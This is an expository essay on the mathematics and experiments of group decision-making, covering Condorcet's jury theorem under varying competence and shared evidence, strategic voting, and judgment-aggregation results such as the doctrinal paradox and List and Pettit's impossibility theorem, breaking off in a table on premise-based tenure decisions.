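Real groups never have members of exactly equal competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a very large group can still be almost certain to decide correctly if its members' average competence stays above 1/2, even if many of them fall below it. But when competence varies, adding a member doesn't always help. Morton and colleagues give the example of three voters with competences of 0.9, 0.65 and 0.65. Their majority is right about 83 per cent of the time, so the most competent voter would do better alone.

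The threshold of 1/2 also applies only when there are two options. Suppose the lead in a town's water could come from the pipes, the river or a storage tank, and each voter blames the pipes with probability 0.4 and the river and the tank with probability 0.3 each. If the pipes are the source, every voter is wrong more often than right, yet a large electorate will almost certainly give the pipes the most votes. Christian List and Robert Goodin proved in 2001 that, with several options, a large group will almost certainly favor the correct one if each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one. A large group can therefore be right even when most of its members are wrong, but not when one wrong answer is more popular than the right one.

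Competence can also depend on the wording of a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a panel of climate experts who must judge whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. Even if it will, their evidence may fit 2.2 or 2.4 degrees just as well, so most of them could reasonably answer no. The same experts might have no trouble judging whether temperature will rise at all.

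The same people may be competent on one question and not on another. Economists are probably better than chance at answering economic questions in general, but as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out, very few foresaw that the banking crisis of 2008 would lead to a major recession. The economists' data made the banks look healthier than they were, and some of their usual assumptions were false. Averaging over many questions hides such cases, and it also creates a problem for the assumption that votes are independent.

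### Independence and shared evidence

A common objection to Condorcet's theorem is that voters influence each other, as they do in an information cascade, and even slight influence can matter. In a model by Philip Boland and colleagues (1989), each member copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. Suppose everyone, including the leader, has a competence of 0.6. When the leader is wrong, a member who copies with probability *c* is right with probability (1 − *c*) × 0.6, which falls below 1/2 once *c* exceeds 1/6. If members copy more often than that, a large group will be right only when its leader is right, which is 60 per cent of the time.

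Dietrich and Spiekermann raise the more basic objection that votes can be dependent even if the voters never communicate. They imagine a government that consults many economists and keeps them apart. The economists have all read the same published figures and learned the same theories, so if the figures are misleading, most of them will be wrong together. Bad weather that gives them all headaches could have the same effect. Because of these common causes, learning that one economist is wrong makes it more likely that the next one is too, which violates the assumption of independence.

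Suppose everyone at a large town meeting has read the same laboratory report about the lead, and such reports point to the true source nine times out of ten. Each person independently interprets the report correctly with probability 0.8. One person is therefore right 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of the time, since a misreading of a wrong report gives the right answer. A group of five is right about 85 per cent of the time, and a very large group about 90 per cent. No group can do better than 90 per cent, however large, because when the report is wrong, a large majority will almost certainly be wrong too.

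Separate tests would not always solve this. A hundred doctors could each run their own test for a virus and all get the same wrong result if something in the patient's body disrupts the test.

A large group can even do worse than its average member. In another example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half of all questions are easy, and each voter answers them correctly with probability 0.99. The other half are difficult, and each voter answers them correctly with probability 0.49. Average competence is again 74 per cent. A large enough group gets nearly all the easy questions right, but it gets nearly all the difficult ones wrong because each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right on them. By the binomial formula, a group of 101 is right about 71 per cent of the time overall and a group of 10,001 about 51 per cent.

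To handle such cases, Dietrich and Spiekermann reformulated the theorem. They define a problem as the correct answer together with every common cause that affects the voters, such as shared evidence and background theories. This allows them to replace both of Condorcet's explicit assumptions:

- Voters err independently given the problem. Once the shared evidence and the other common causes are fixed, only private differences between voters remain.
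- Voters' competence varies from problem to problem but is the same for all of them on any one problem, and it tends to exceed 1/2. This means that a competence of 0.6 is at least as common as one of 0.4, 0.8 at least as common as 0.2, and so on for every such pair.

They proved that, on these assumptions, larger groups are still at least as accurate on average as smaller ones. But as the group grows, its accuracy approaches the proportion of problems on which competence exceeds 1/2, plus half the proportion on which it equals 1/2. If economists face misleading problems 20 per cent of the time and easy ones the rest of the time, a very large panel of them will be right about 80 per cent of the time.

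One of their illustrations has the following distribution:

| Competence on the problem | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 35% |
| 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.0 | 5% |

A single voter facing this mix is right 57 per cent of the time, and a group of five about 60 per cent. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches a limit of 65 per cent. A group of 101 is already close to that limit, so millions more voters would add almost nothing. Education could improve accuracy considerably by making misleading problems easier, whereas in Condorcet's version a large electorate with a competence above 1/2 hardly needs education.

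The new assumption about independence is much easier to defend than the old one, but the theorem now depends more on the assumption that voters find problems easy at least as often as misleading. The example with competences of 0.99 and 0.49 violates this second assumption, because no problems with a competence of 0.51 offset those at 0.49. Real voting might violate it too. Groups seldom vote on questions that nearly everyone gets right, so the questions that reach a ballot may include an unusual number of misleading ones. The theorem also concerns averages over many problems. On a misleading problem, enlarging the group still makes a correct decision less likely.

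### Sincere voting

People who all want the correct decision may not vote for what they believe, because a single vote changes the result only when the others are evenly split, and that split is itself evidence about which decision is correct.

Five people each have a test kit of the kind described earlier, which points to the river 95 per cent of the time when the river is the source of the lead and 60 per cent of the time when the pipes are. Both sources are equally likely at the start. One member's kit points to the river, so she thinks the river more likely. Her vote matters only if the other four split two against two, and if they are voting on their own kits, two of those kits must point to the pipes. Kits rarely point to the pipes when the river is the source, so three readings for the river and two for the pipes make the pipes about 16 times as likely as the river. She should therefore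 vote for the pipes, even though her own kit led her to think the river more likely.

If everyone reasoned this way, all five would vote for the pipes whatever their kits showed, wasting the group's information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a jury that unanimously acquits a defendant every juror thinks is guilty. This outcome isn't stable either, because the reasoning assumes that the others vote sincerely. The problem doesn't arise when both options are equally likely at the start and the kits are equally reliable in both directions. A two-to-two split among the other four then cancels out, so each member does best to follow her own kit.

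In experiments, people mostly vote sincerely. Morton and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, in which voters under majority rule followed their own evidence 94 per cent of the time. In *Why Do Committees Work?*, participants could message each other about their private evidence before voting, and they told the truth. Their committees made better decisions than standard game theory predicts, even when the theory allows for a dislike of lying. People may be unable to work out the strategic argument, or they may prefer to vote honestly. Either way, insincere voting looks like a smaller threat to Condorcet's conclusion than shared error.

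### The miracle of aggregation

Voters have good reasons to know little about politics, as Downs argued. Some defenders of democracy reply that an electorate can decide well even if most of its members know nothing, because the uninformed vote at random and their votes cancel out, which leaves the informed to decide. This argument is known as the miracle of aggregation.

Suppose 1,000 voters in an electorate of 10,000 know the correct answer and the other 9,000 vote by tossing coins. About 4,500 of the coin-tossers vote each way, so the correct option wins by roughly 5,500 votes to 4,500. The wrong option wins only if more than 5,000 of the 9,000 coin-tossers vote for it, and the chance of this is far below one in a trillion.

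Critics reply that uninformed voters make systematic errors rather than choosing at random. Even a small bias towards the wrong option can outweigh the informed voters. If a share *s* of the electorate is always right and everyone else is right with probability *r*, the correct option can expect a majority only when *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r* is greater than 1/2. With 10 per cent informed, *r* must be above about 44 per cent. If *r* is 43 per cent in an electorate of 10,000, the correct option can expect only 4,870 votes and loses more than 99 times in 100. With only 1 per cent informed, the correct option can expect to lose if *r* is just over half a percentage point below 50 per cent.

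The best-known evidence for the miracle of aggregation comes from the English scientist Francis Galton. At a cattle fair in 1906, visitors wrote down their guesses of an ox's slaughtered weight. The middle guess was within 0.8 per cent of the true figure, but this result depended on the guesses being centred near the truth. The mathematical version of the argument requires individual estimates to be correct on average, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "suspicious".

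Caplan found that the public and economists disagree in consistent directions, which is evidence on the other side, at least for economic policy. But his surveys do not measure how far the public's lean shifts votes on any particular question, and the calculation above depends on that figure.

Random errors can also harm a group's decision when the group is too small for them to cancel out. Elbittar and colleagues ran an experiment in Mexico City with committees of three or seven. Each member could pay for a piece of evidence about which of two options was better, and could then vote or abstain. In theory, a member without evidence should abstain under majority rule and leave the decision to those who have some. Many uninformed members voted anyway, and they were also less likely to buy evidence.

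The researchers could account for this behaviour by assuming that some members trusted their own hunches. They estimated that about 40 per cent did in three of the four versions of the experiment. In their model, hunches for each option are equally common, so they would tend to cancel out in a large electorate. But in a committee of three, two members with the same hunch can outvote the only one who paid for evidence.

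### Experiments with biased voters

Most experiments on Condorcet's theorem use questions that are easy to get right. The experimenter draws a ball from one of two jars, one mostly red and the other mostly blue, and nearly everyone who sees a red ball correctly infers that it more likely came from the mostly red jar. Majority voting can hardly reduce accuracy on such a question. Morton and colleagues wanted questions that most people would get wrong.

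The researchers recruited 291 students at the University of Copenhagen and used 30 quiz questions, each with two possible answers. Twenty-five of the students answered alone and earned money for their own accuracy. They used these students' results to classify the questions. Fifteen were easy, meaning that at least 60 per cent of the 25 students got them right. Eight were misleading, meaning that 40 per cent or fewer got them right, and the other seven were hard.

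The remaining students voted in groups of five, which the researchers reshuffled for every question. Each member earned 10 Danish kroner, about €1.40, whenever the majority was right, regardless of their own vote. Nobody could discuss the questions or abstain, and nobody learned the answers until the end.

Some groups received no information about other voters. Others first chose an answer, then saw what share of earlier voters had picked each option, and could change their minds. A third set saw only what share of earlier voters had been right, without learning which answer they had chosen. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

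| Questions | Individual votes, no information | Groups, no information | Groups shown earlier opinions | Groups shown earlier success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76% | 87% | 97% | 90% |
| Hard | 50% | 53% | 41% | 50% |
| Misleading | 36% | 28% | 8% | 29% |
| All | 59% | 63% | 60% | 65% |

Without outside information, voting helped on easy questions and hurt on misleading ones, as the theory predicts. For groups of five, the binomial formula predicts a correct majority 91 per cent of the time at a competence of 0.76 and 25 per cent at 0.36. The observed figures, 87 and 28, are less extreme, as expected when competence varies among the questions in each category. The gain on easy questions was far too large to be chance. The loss on misleading ones was less certain, since a difference of that size would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

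Over all 30 questions, groups still did slightly better than individuals, scoring 63 per cent against 59 per cent. That fits Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, since there were nearly twice as many easy questions as misleading ones. But the researchers chose the mix of questions, so the overall figure does not measure how often majorities are right outside the laboratory.

Seeing earlier opinions made groups better on easy questions and much worse on misleading ones. In Morton and colleagues' model, a voter should trust a previous group of five over her own judgment if its majority was larger than one vote. This is sensible if most voters are usually right, but it makes the error worse when the earlier majority was wrong. The students' confidence also rose on misleading questions after they saw the earlier votes. Across all question types, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, leaving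 these groups at 60 per cent.

Knowing the earlier success rates should have helped the groups. A student who learns that only 30 per cent of earlier voters got a question right can infer that her own answer is probably wrong too, because she is probably like them. Since there are only two options, she should switch to the other. If everyone reasoned this way, groups would be right about 75 per cent of the time on a question that members alone would get right 36 per cent of the time. In fact, groups were right on misleading questions 29 per cent of the time, almost the same as without the information.

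A few students did draw the right conclusion. Those who saw success rates answered 40 per cent of misleading questions correctly, compared with 36 per cent for those who saw nothing. When students who saw success rates switched answers on these questions, they switched to the correct one 63 per cent of the time. They also became less confident. But they changed only about 10 per cent of their answers over the whole experiment, too few to reverse many majorities.

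Morton and colleagues suggest two main reasons. The first is that the inference takes an extra step, since a student has to work out what other people's failure implies about her own answer. Students who did better on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers were also more often right in the experiment. The second possible reason is overconfidence. The 25 students who worked alone guessed, on average, that they had answered 67 per cent of the questions correctly, while the true figure was 60 per cent. Only one thought he or she had been wrong more often than right. A student who thinks most people get a question wrong but that she got it right has no reason to switch.

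Letting people abstain would probably not have helped much either, because students who were wrong were no less confident than those who were right. Morton and colleagues think that voters would have done almost perfectly if they had learned both what earlier groups chose and how well it turned out. That is harder to arrange in politics, because a policy that works in one country may fail in another. A real group would also look up the answers to questions like those in the quiz.

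Voters can do badly even when nobody tries to mislead them, because people often combine evidence incorrectly. Bottom, Ladha and Miller (2002), in *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment*, ran two experiments comparing people's judgments with Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in light of new evidence. Some pieces of evidence were more informative than others. Under certain conditions, people became less accurate as they received more information. Majority rule combined individual judgments effectively on some problems, but on the most difficult ones it failed to reduce the members' bias.

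The test kits for lead show that extra information can do harm. A reading that points to the pipes is strong evidence, because it is eight times as likely when the pipes are the source as when the river is. A reading that points to the river is only about 1.6 times as likely when the river is the source. Someone who counts every reading equally and goes with the majority will be right 67.5 per cent of the time with one kit, but only about 66 per cent with five. Someone who weighs the five readings correctly will conclude that the pipes are the source if even one reading points to them, and will be right about 85 per cent of the time.

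Voting makes the counting error worse when the pipes are the source. One person who counts five readings is then right 32 per cent of the time. If five such people each use five kits and take a majority vote, they are right only 19 per cent of the time, although their 25 readings contain far more information than any one person's five. More kits would not help people who count this way, but explaining that a reading for the pipes deserves more weight could.

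## Why consistent individual judgments can add up to an inconsistent group judgment

In the examples so far, each group voted on a single question. Many decisions depend on several connected questions, as when a court must decide what happened before it can decide who owes what. In such cases, majority voting can produce contradictory answers even when each member's own answers are consistent.

### The three judges

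The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager published the best-known example in 1993. Three judges hear a breach-of-contract case. By law, the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he breached it, but not otherwise. The judges agree on the law but disagree about the facts.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid contract? | yes | yes | no | yes |
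| Breach? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Liable? | yes | no | no | no |

The court can reach its verdict in two ways. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote directly on liability, and the defendant wins by two votes to one. Under the premise-based procedure, they vote on each premise and deduce the conclusion from the results. Two of the three think there was a valid contract and two think there was a breach, so the defendant is liable.

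Kornhauser and Sager called this conflict between the two procedures the doctrinal paradox. The conclusion-based procedure gives the verdict that most of the judges would have given alone, while the premise-based procedure lets the court justify its verdict with the reasons the law recognizes. When the procedures conflict, the court has to give up one of these advantages.

The philosophers Philip Pettit and Christian List drew a different lesson from the case. If the court adopts the majority's view on every question, including the law, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, that anyone who breaches a valid contract is liable, and that the defendant is not liable. These views contradict one another, and no judge holds all of them. Pettit called the problem the discursive dilemma.

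Many writers use "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" interchangeably, but Mongin (2012) distinguishes them in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*. The doctrinal paradox is a disagreement between two procedures, so it requires a division into premises and conclusion. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction among the majority's own judgments, which can arise without that division. Mongin also doubts that a legal doctrine should be put to a vote, since it may be a rule that binds the judges rather than an opinion they hold. This objection is fair for a court but weaker for a political party or a committee that chooses its own principles.

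The judges in the example can't all be right about the facts, but each could have weighed the evidence sensibly, and each applied the law correctly. The majority judgments contradict each other because a different pair of judges forms each majority. Judges 1 and 2 believe there was a contract, judges 1 and 3 believe there was a breach, and judges 2 and 3 reject liability.

List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, describes exactly when majority judgments can be inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. The propositions must include three or more that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one were dropped, such as "valid contract", "breach" and "not liable". Two conflicting propositions are not enough, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to contradict herself. Three majorities may have no member in common, so the group can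 accept all three propositions without anyone contradicting herself.

Condorcet's voting paradox has the same structure. Suppose one member of the water committee ranks the filter first, new pipes second and phosphate third. A second ranks pipes first, phosphate second and the filter third, and a third ranks phosphate first, the filter second and pipes third. Two of the three then prefer the filter to pipes, two prefer pipes to phosphate, and two prefer phosphate to the filter. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

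Groups that estimate quantities have the same problem. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts forecasting a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output (GDP), which is the product of the first two.

| | Output per worker (€) | Workers | GDP (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
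| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

Although each expert's figures multiply correctly, the medians do not, since €106,000 times 26 million is €2,756 billion. The averages don't either, since their product is €3,090 billion. The panel would therefore publish an inconsistent forecast whether it used medians or averages.

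### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that no voting rule that shares a few of majority voting's most attractive features can avoid the problem.

The agenda is the set of propositions that the group has to judge, together with their negations. A person's judgment set contains the propositions on the agenda that they accept. It is complete if, for every proposition on the agenda, it contains either that proposition or its negation, and consistent if everything in it can be true together. In this setting, an aggregation rule takes one judgment set from each member and returns one for the group.

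Suppose the agenda contains two unrelated propositions *p* and *q*, the proposition "both *p* and *q*", and the negations of all three. List and Pettit's theorem says that no aggregation rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of complete and consistent judgment sets.
- **Anonymity.** All members count equally, so the result stays the same if two members swap their judgment sets.
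- **Systematicity.** Whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
- **Complete and consistent output.** The group's judgment set is always complete and consistent.

The contract case is enough to prove this for three members. Let *p* be "there was a valid contract" and *q* be "there was a breach". Judges 1 and 2 accept *p*, judges 1 and 3 accept *q*, and judges 2 and 3 accept "not both *p* and *q*", so each proposition has two supporters. Anonymity means it doesn't matter which two judges support a proposition, and systematicity means it doesn't matter which proposition they support. The court must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three.

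The court contradicts itself whether it accepts or rejects all three propositions. If it accepts them, it holds that *p* is true, that *q* is true, and that they are not both true. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept their negations, so it holds that *p* is false, that *q* is false, and that both are true.

The proof doesn't assume majority rule, so it also rules out any other threshold. It extends easily to larger groups, and Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation*, gives a construction for any odd number of members. In a group of seven, for example, three members could accept both *p* and *q*, one only *p*, one only *q*, and two neither. Then *p*, *q* and "not both" have four supporters each, and the same argument applies. In an even-numbered group, half the members can accept "both" and the other half "not both", which forces the group to accept both of these contradictory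 propositions or neither.

Giving up anonymity alone does not help much. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later proved that the only rules left are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular member's judgments. List and Pettit suggest a milder version, in which one person may decide only when the votes conflict, and the other members can appeal.

Systematicity is the easiest condition to question. It requires both independence, meaning that the group judges each proposition without considering members' views on the others, and neutrality, meaning that it applies the same standard to every proposition. Mongin argues that systematicity has no moral or rational appeal of its own, because it ignores what the propositions mean. A court may have good reason to treat "he is liable" differently from "he is not liable".

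Suppose the court needs all three judges to agree before it finds that there was a valid contract, and likewise for breach and for liability, and otherwise finds the opposite. In the contract case, it consistently finds no contract, no breach and no liability. This rule satisfies every condition except neutrality, because all three judges must agree to find a breach but one is enough to find that there was none. One mistaken judge can therefore decide the case for the defendant.

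The rule also fails if the agenda grows. Suppose the court must also decide whether at least one of the two premises is true. All three judges say yes, so the court says yes, although it has already denied both premises. List reviews theorems showing that independence is already too strong a requirement on agendas with enough logical connections. Only dictatorships satisfy it together with universal domain, respect for unanimous judgments, and complete, consistent output.

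### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The premise-based procedure avoids contradiction by giving up independence. The court ignores its members' views on liability and deduces its own from the majority judgments on the premises. The result is complete and consistent as long as the premises are logically independent of each other and together settle the conclusion.

A group can reach a decision that none of its members supports. List and Pettit describe an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree to forgo it only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

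| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Forgo the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

The premise-based procedure commits them to forgoing the rise, although all three are against it.

The members must also agree on which propositions are the premises, and logic does not settle that. Suppose the three judges voted first on the contract and then on liability. The majority would find that there was a valid contract and that the defendant is not liable. The court would therefore conclude that he did not breach the contract, even though two of the three judges believe he did. Whoever sets the order of the votes can influence the result.

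Members can also influence the outcome by voting insincerely. Judge 3 thinks there was a breach but no contract, so she disagrees when the premise-based procedure finds the defendant liable. If she votes that there was no breach, the court finds no breach by two votes to one and the defendant wins. According to List, a rule is safe from this kind of manipulation only if it satisfies independence and extra support for a proposition never causes the group to reject it. Giving up independence therefore makes strategic voting possible.

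Under the conclusion-based procedure, judge 3 would gain nothing by lying. The court avoids contradiction by saying nothing about the premises, so its judgment is incomplete. It can announce that the defendant is not liable, but it cannot say whether that is because there was no contract or because there was no breach. A later court looking for guidance will find only the verdict. Which of the two procedures reaches the truth more often depends on the members' competence.

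### Supermajorities and incomplete judgments

A group can also leave some questions open by requiring more than a simple majority. In the contract case, any threshold above two-thirds rules out contradiction. Suppose 30 people vote and a proposition needs 21 votes to pass. For "contract", "breach" and "not liable" all to pass, they would need at least 63 votes in total. But 30 consistent people can cast at most 60, because each can accept only two of the three. A threshold of 20 is too low. If ten people vote like each of the three judges, each proposition gets exactly 20 votes and all three pass.

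In general, the threshold must be above (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the size of the largest set of propositions on the agenda that is inconsistent but becomes consistent if any one is dropped. The more premises a decision has, the closer the group must come to unanimity. Small minorities can then block almost any decision. List thinks the rule might suit bodies that value consensus, such as the UN Security Council, but sees a risk of stalemate.

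A supermajority rule can also leave a group unable to draw an obvious conclusion. Suppose 12 of the 30 accept both the contract and the breach, nine accept only the contract, and nine accept only the breach. Each premise has 21 votes and passes. Liability has 12 votes and "not liable" has 18, so neither passes. The group accepts that there was a valid contract and a breach but reaches no judgment on whether the defendant is liable.

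Letting a group stay silent on some questions gains very little if it must still accept whatever follows from the things it has accepted. Peter Gärdenfors had criticized completeness, the requirement that the group take a position on every question, as a "strong and unnatural assumption" and suggested that the impossibility results depended on it. Dietrich and List (2006), in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, showed that without completeness, the only rules that satisfy universal domain and systematicity and respect unanimous judgment sets are oligarchies, in which the group accepts a proposition if and only if every member of some fixed subgroup accepts it.

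The contract case shows why. Suppose support from judges 1 and 2 is enough for the court to accept a proposition, and so is support from judges 1 and 3. The court then accepts that there was a contract and that it was breached, so it must also accept liability, which only judge 1 accepts. Judge 1's support is therefore enough on that question and, by systematicity, on every other. By the same reasoning, whenever two sets of members are each sufficient, the members who belong to both are sufficient on their own. Repeating this step leaves a smallest sufficient set, whose members are the oligarchs.

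If judges 1 and 2 are the oligarchs, the court finds a valid contract but reaches no judgment on breach or liability. If all members must count equally, everyone is an oligarch and the group accepts only what is unanimous, so the three judges decide none of the questions. If the group must answer every question, there can be only one oligarch, a dictator.

Dietrich and List's result applies to groups that decide each proposition by a separate vote. It does not apply to the premise-based procedure, which lets votes on one proposition decide another. It also does not apply to ordinary supermajority rules, but only because they allow a group to accept some propositions without accepting what follows from them.

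### Compromise and restricted disagreement

Distance-based rules treat the problem as one of finding the best compromise. They consider only complete and consistent judgment sets, count how many individual judgments each one contradicts, and choose the one with the lowest total. Suppose seven judges hear the contract case. Three vote like judge 1, two like judge 2 and two like judge 3. The majority favours the contract by five to two and the breach by five to two, but rejects liability by four to three. The totals are as follows:

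| Possible ruling | Judgments it contradicts |
|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liable | 8 |
| Contract, no breach, not liable | 10 |
| No contract, breach, not liable | 10 |
| No contract, no breach, not liable | 13 |

Under this method, the court should find the defendant liable, which overrules the majority on the question where the vote was closest. Nobody has to decide in advance which propositions are premises. But the method can't settle the original three-judge case that inspired the theory, because the first three rulings tie with four disagreements each. Like the premise-based procedure, it gives up independence and is open to strategic voting. It is also hard to use on a long agenda, since Endriss reports that finding the winning judgment set is highly intractable in the worst case, whereas the premise-based result is quick to compute.

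List showed that majority voting gives consistent results if the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. The three judges would meet this condition if judge 3 changed her mind and decided that there was no breach either.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid contract? | yes | yes | no |
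| Breach? | yes | no | no |
| Liable? | yes | no | no |

Every majority now includes judge 2, who stands in the middle of the line. The court's judgments match hers, so they are consistent if hers are. The line might run from left to right in politics, or from cautious to bold.

This solution gives up universal domain, because it works only for groups whose members happen to disagree in this way. A group can't adopt it by changing its rules, though List and Pettit mention the hope that discussion will bring members' views into this pattern.

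### When new information arrives

A group that has reached a consistent set of judgments may have to revise it. Suppose the three members of a town's works committee judge whether the town has won a grant, whether the grant would guarantee that a job gets done this year, and whether the job will get done this year. The only impossible combination is that the town has the grant, the grant guarantees the job gets done this year, and the job won't get done this year.

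| | Has the grant? | Grant guarantees completion? | Done this year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | no | yes | no |
| Member 2 | no | no | yes |
| Member 3 | no | no | no |
| Majority | no | no | no |

Then a letter arrives awarding the grant. This fact does not conflict with the committee's existing judgments, so the committee could add it to them and still expect the job to remain unfinished.

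Alternatively, the members could revise their own judgments and vote again. Member 1 must change her mind about either the guarantee or the completion date. She has no reason to doubt the guarantee, so she concludes that the job will be done. Member 2 already thought so, and the two of them now outvote the third member. The same people with the same information reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they vote before or after they take in the news. A chair who knows that the letter is coming could influence the outcome by choosing the date of the vote.

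Dynamic rationality is the requirement that the order should make no difference. Majority voting fails it here, and other rules do little better. Suppose that people who revise their judgments always accept the news, change nothing if they already believed it, and remain complete and consistent. Then on any agenda where majority voting can produce a contradiction, no rule can guarantee dynamic rationality if it meets all of these conditions:

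- It satisfies universal domain and systematicity.
- Its result is not fixed in advance.
- Extra support for a proposition never causes the group to reject it.
- It is not an oligarchy.

The result is striking because it doesn't require the group's judgments to be consistent at any time. It only compares the two orders.

The premise-based procedure can pass the test if the members and the group both revise their judgments by updating the premises first and then deducing the conclusion. The committee would treat the grant and the guarantee as premises and reach the same view in either order. Oddly, though, if the committee learned directly that the job was finished, it could not simply accept this, because it forms its view of the conclusion only from the premises.

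Groups that work with probabilities have a similar difficulty. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) extends the requirement of dynamic rationality to groups that learn the truth of one proposition after another. Suppose one expert gives the pipes a 60 per cent chance of being the source of the lead, the river 20 and the storage tank 20. Another gives the pipes 10 per cent, the river 30 and the tank 60. A test then rules out the tank. If the experts update before the group averages their estimates, they give the pipes 75 and 25 per cent, which average to 50. If the group averages first, it gives the pipes 35 per cent and the river 25, and the test then raises the pipes to 35/60, or about 58 per cent.

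The second method gives the first expert twice as much weight, because that expert had thought it twice as likely that the tank was not the source. That may be a reasonable response to the test. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of rules and at least four possible states of the world, only dictatorships give the same result in both orders. It argues that a rule whose result depends on the order need not be defective. This defence is stronger for probabilities than for the works committee, where the order of events changed the answer but gave no evidence that anyone's judgment was more reliable.

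### When members contradict themselves

Real people are often inconsistent, and List and Pettit acknowledge that few groups meet their assumption that every member's judgments are consistent. Dropping the assumption does not weaken their theorem, because a rule that also had to handle inconsistent members would still have to handle consistent ones, and it would still fail in the contract case.

Inconsistent members can nevertheless form a consistent group. Suppose the judges all misapply the law, each in a different way.

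| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each of the three judges contradicts the law by misapplying it on one question, but the majority's judgments are consistent. The judges make their mistakes on different questions, so the other two outvote each mistake. This is the reverse of the original case, and together the two cases show that having consistent members is neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to be consistent.

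The outcome is worse when the members are all inconsistent in the same way. If all three judges accept that there was a valid contract and a breach but deny liability, majority voting reproduces their contradiction. If they are right about the contract and the breach, they are an irrational majority on liability, because their verdict is false and conflicts with their own premises.

*Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints* (Endriss, 2018) separates the constraints that members obey from those that the group's decision must satisfy. In one example, a town council can afford only two of three projects: refurbishing a school, holding a summer festival and building a car park. Two of the five councillors vote for the school and the festival, one for the school and the car park, one for the car park alone, and one for all three. The school gets four votes and the others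 get three each, so the council approves all three and exceeds its budget, although only one councillor voted to overspend.

Endriss proved that majority voting is guaranteed to satisfy the group's constraint only if two conditions hold. First, any judgments that satisfy the members' constraint must also satisfy the group's. Second, any requirement on the group that essentially involves three or more propositions must follow from a requirement on the members that involves at most two. Suppose the council must fund at least one of the three projects. If each councillor has to support the school or the festival, at least one of those two will get three or more of the five votes. But if each councillor only has to support one of the three projects, the votes may split so that all three fail.

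Inconsistent members also undermine some of the ways to avoid an inconsistent group judgment. A supermajority rule prevents contradiction only because no member accepts all the conflicting propositions, and ordering members along a line helps only if the middle member is consistent. Distance-based rules still give a consistent result because they choose only among consistent sets of judgments. But if all three judges accept that there was a contract and a breach yet deny liability, these rules produce another three-way tie, since changing any one of the three judgments would restore consistency.

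The defendant is liable in that case under the premise-based procedure. The judges vote only on the premises and do not draw the conclusion themselves, so their mistakes in applying the law cannot affect the verdict, although their mistakes about the facts still can.

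## Right group conclusions reached from mistaken premises

A group that is wrong about the facts can still make the right decision. *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth* (Hartmann and Sprenger, 2011) describes a city council that will build a new harbour only if two premises are true: existing harbours cannot meet the demand, and the new one would not badly affect a nearby marine reserve. Suppose existing harbours cannot meet the demand, but the new one would ruin the reserve. Three of the five councillors wrongly believe that the new harbour isn't needed and that the reserve would be safe. The other two are right about both premises. All five vote against the harbour, which is the correct decision.

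The three councillors form a majority that is wrong about each premise. The council still decides correctly because a plan that must meet two conditions fails if it misses either one, even if the council is wrong about which one it misses. This works only when the plan should be rejected, since approving a good plan requires a majority to be right about both conditions.

### Right for any reason and right for the right reasons

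How often a group is right by mistake depends on how it votes. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz compared voting on the premises with voting on the conclusion. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, use the example of a university department that should give a lecturer tenure, a permanent post, only if she is good enough at both teaching and research. Their model takes from Condorcet's jury theorem an odd number of independent members with the same competence *p*, here on each premise, and adds two assumptions:

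- A member's error about teaching is independent of any error about research.
- Each premise is true with probability *q*, independently of the other.

Let *M* be the probability that a majority is right about a single premise. The chance of a correct decision then depends on the candidate:

| Candidate is good at | Premise-based procedure is right | One member is right about tenure |
|---|---|---|
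| Both | *M*² | *p*² |
| Only one | 1 − *M*(1 − *M*) | 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) |
| Neither | 1 − (1 − *M*)² | 1 − (1 − *p*)² |

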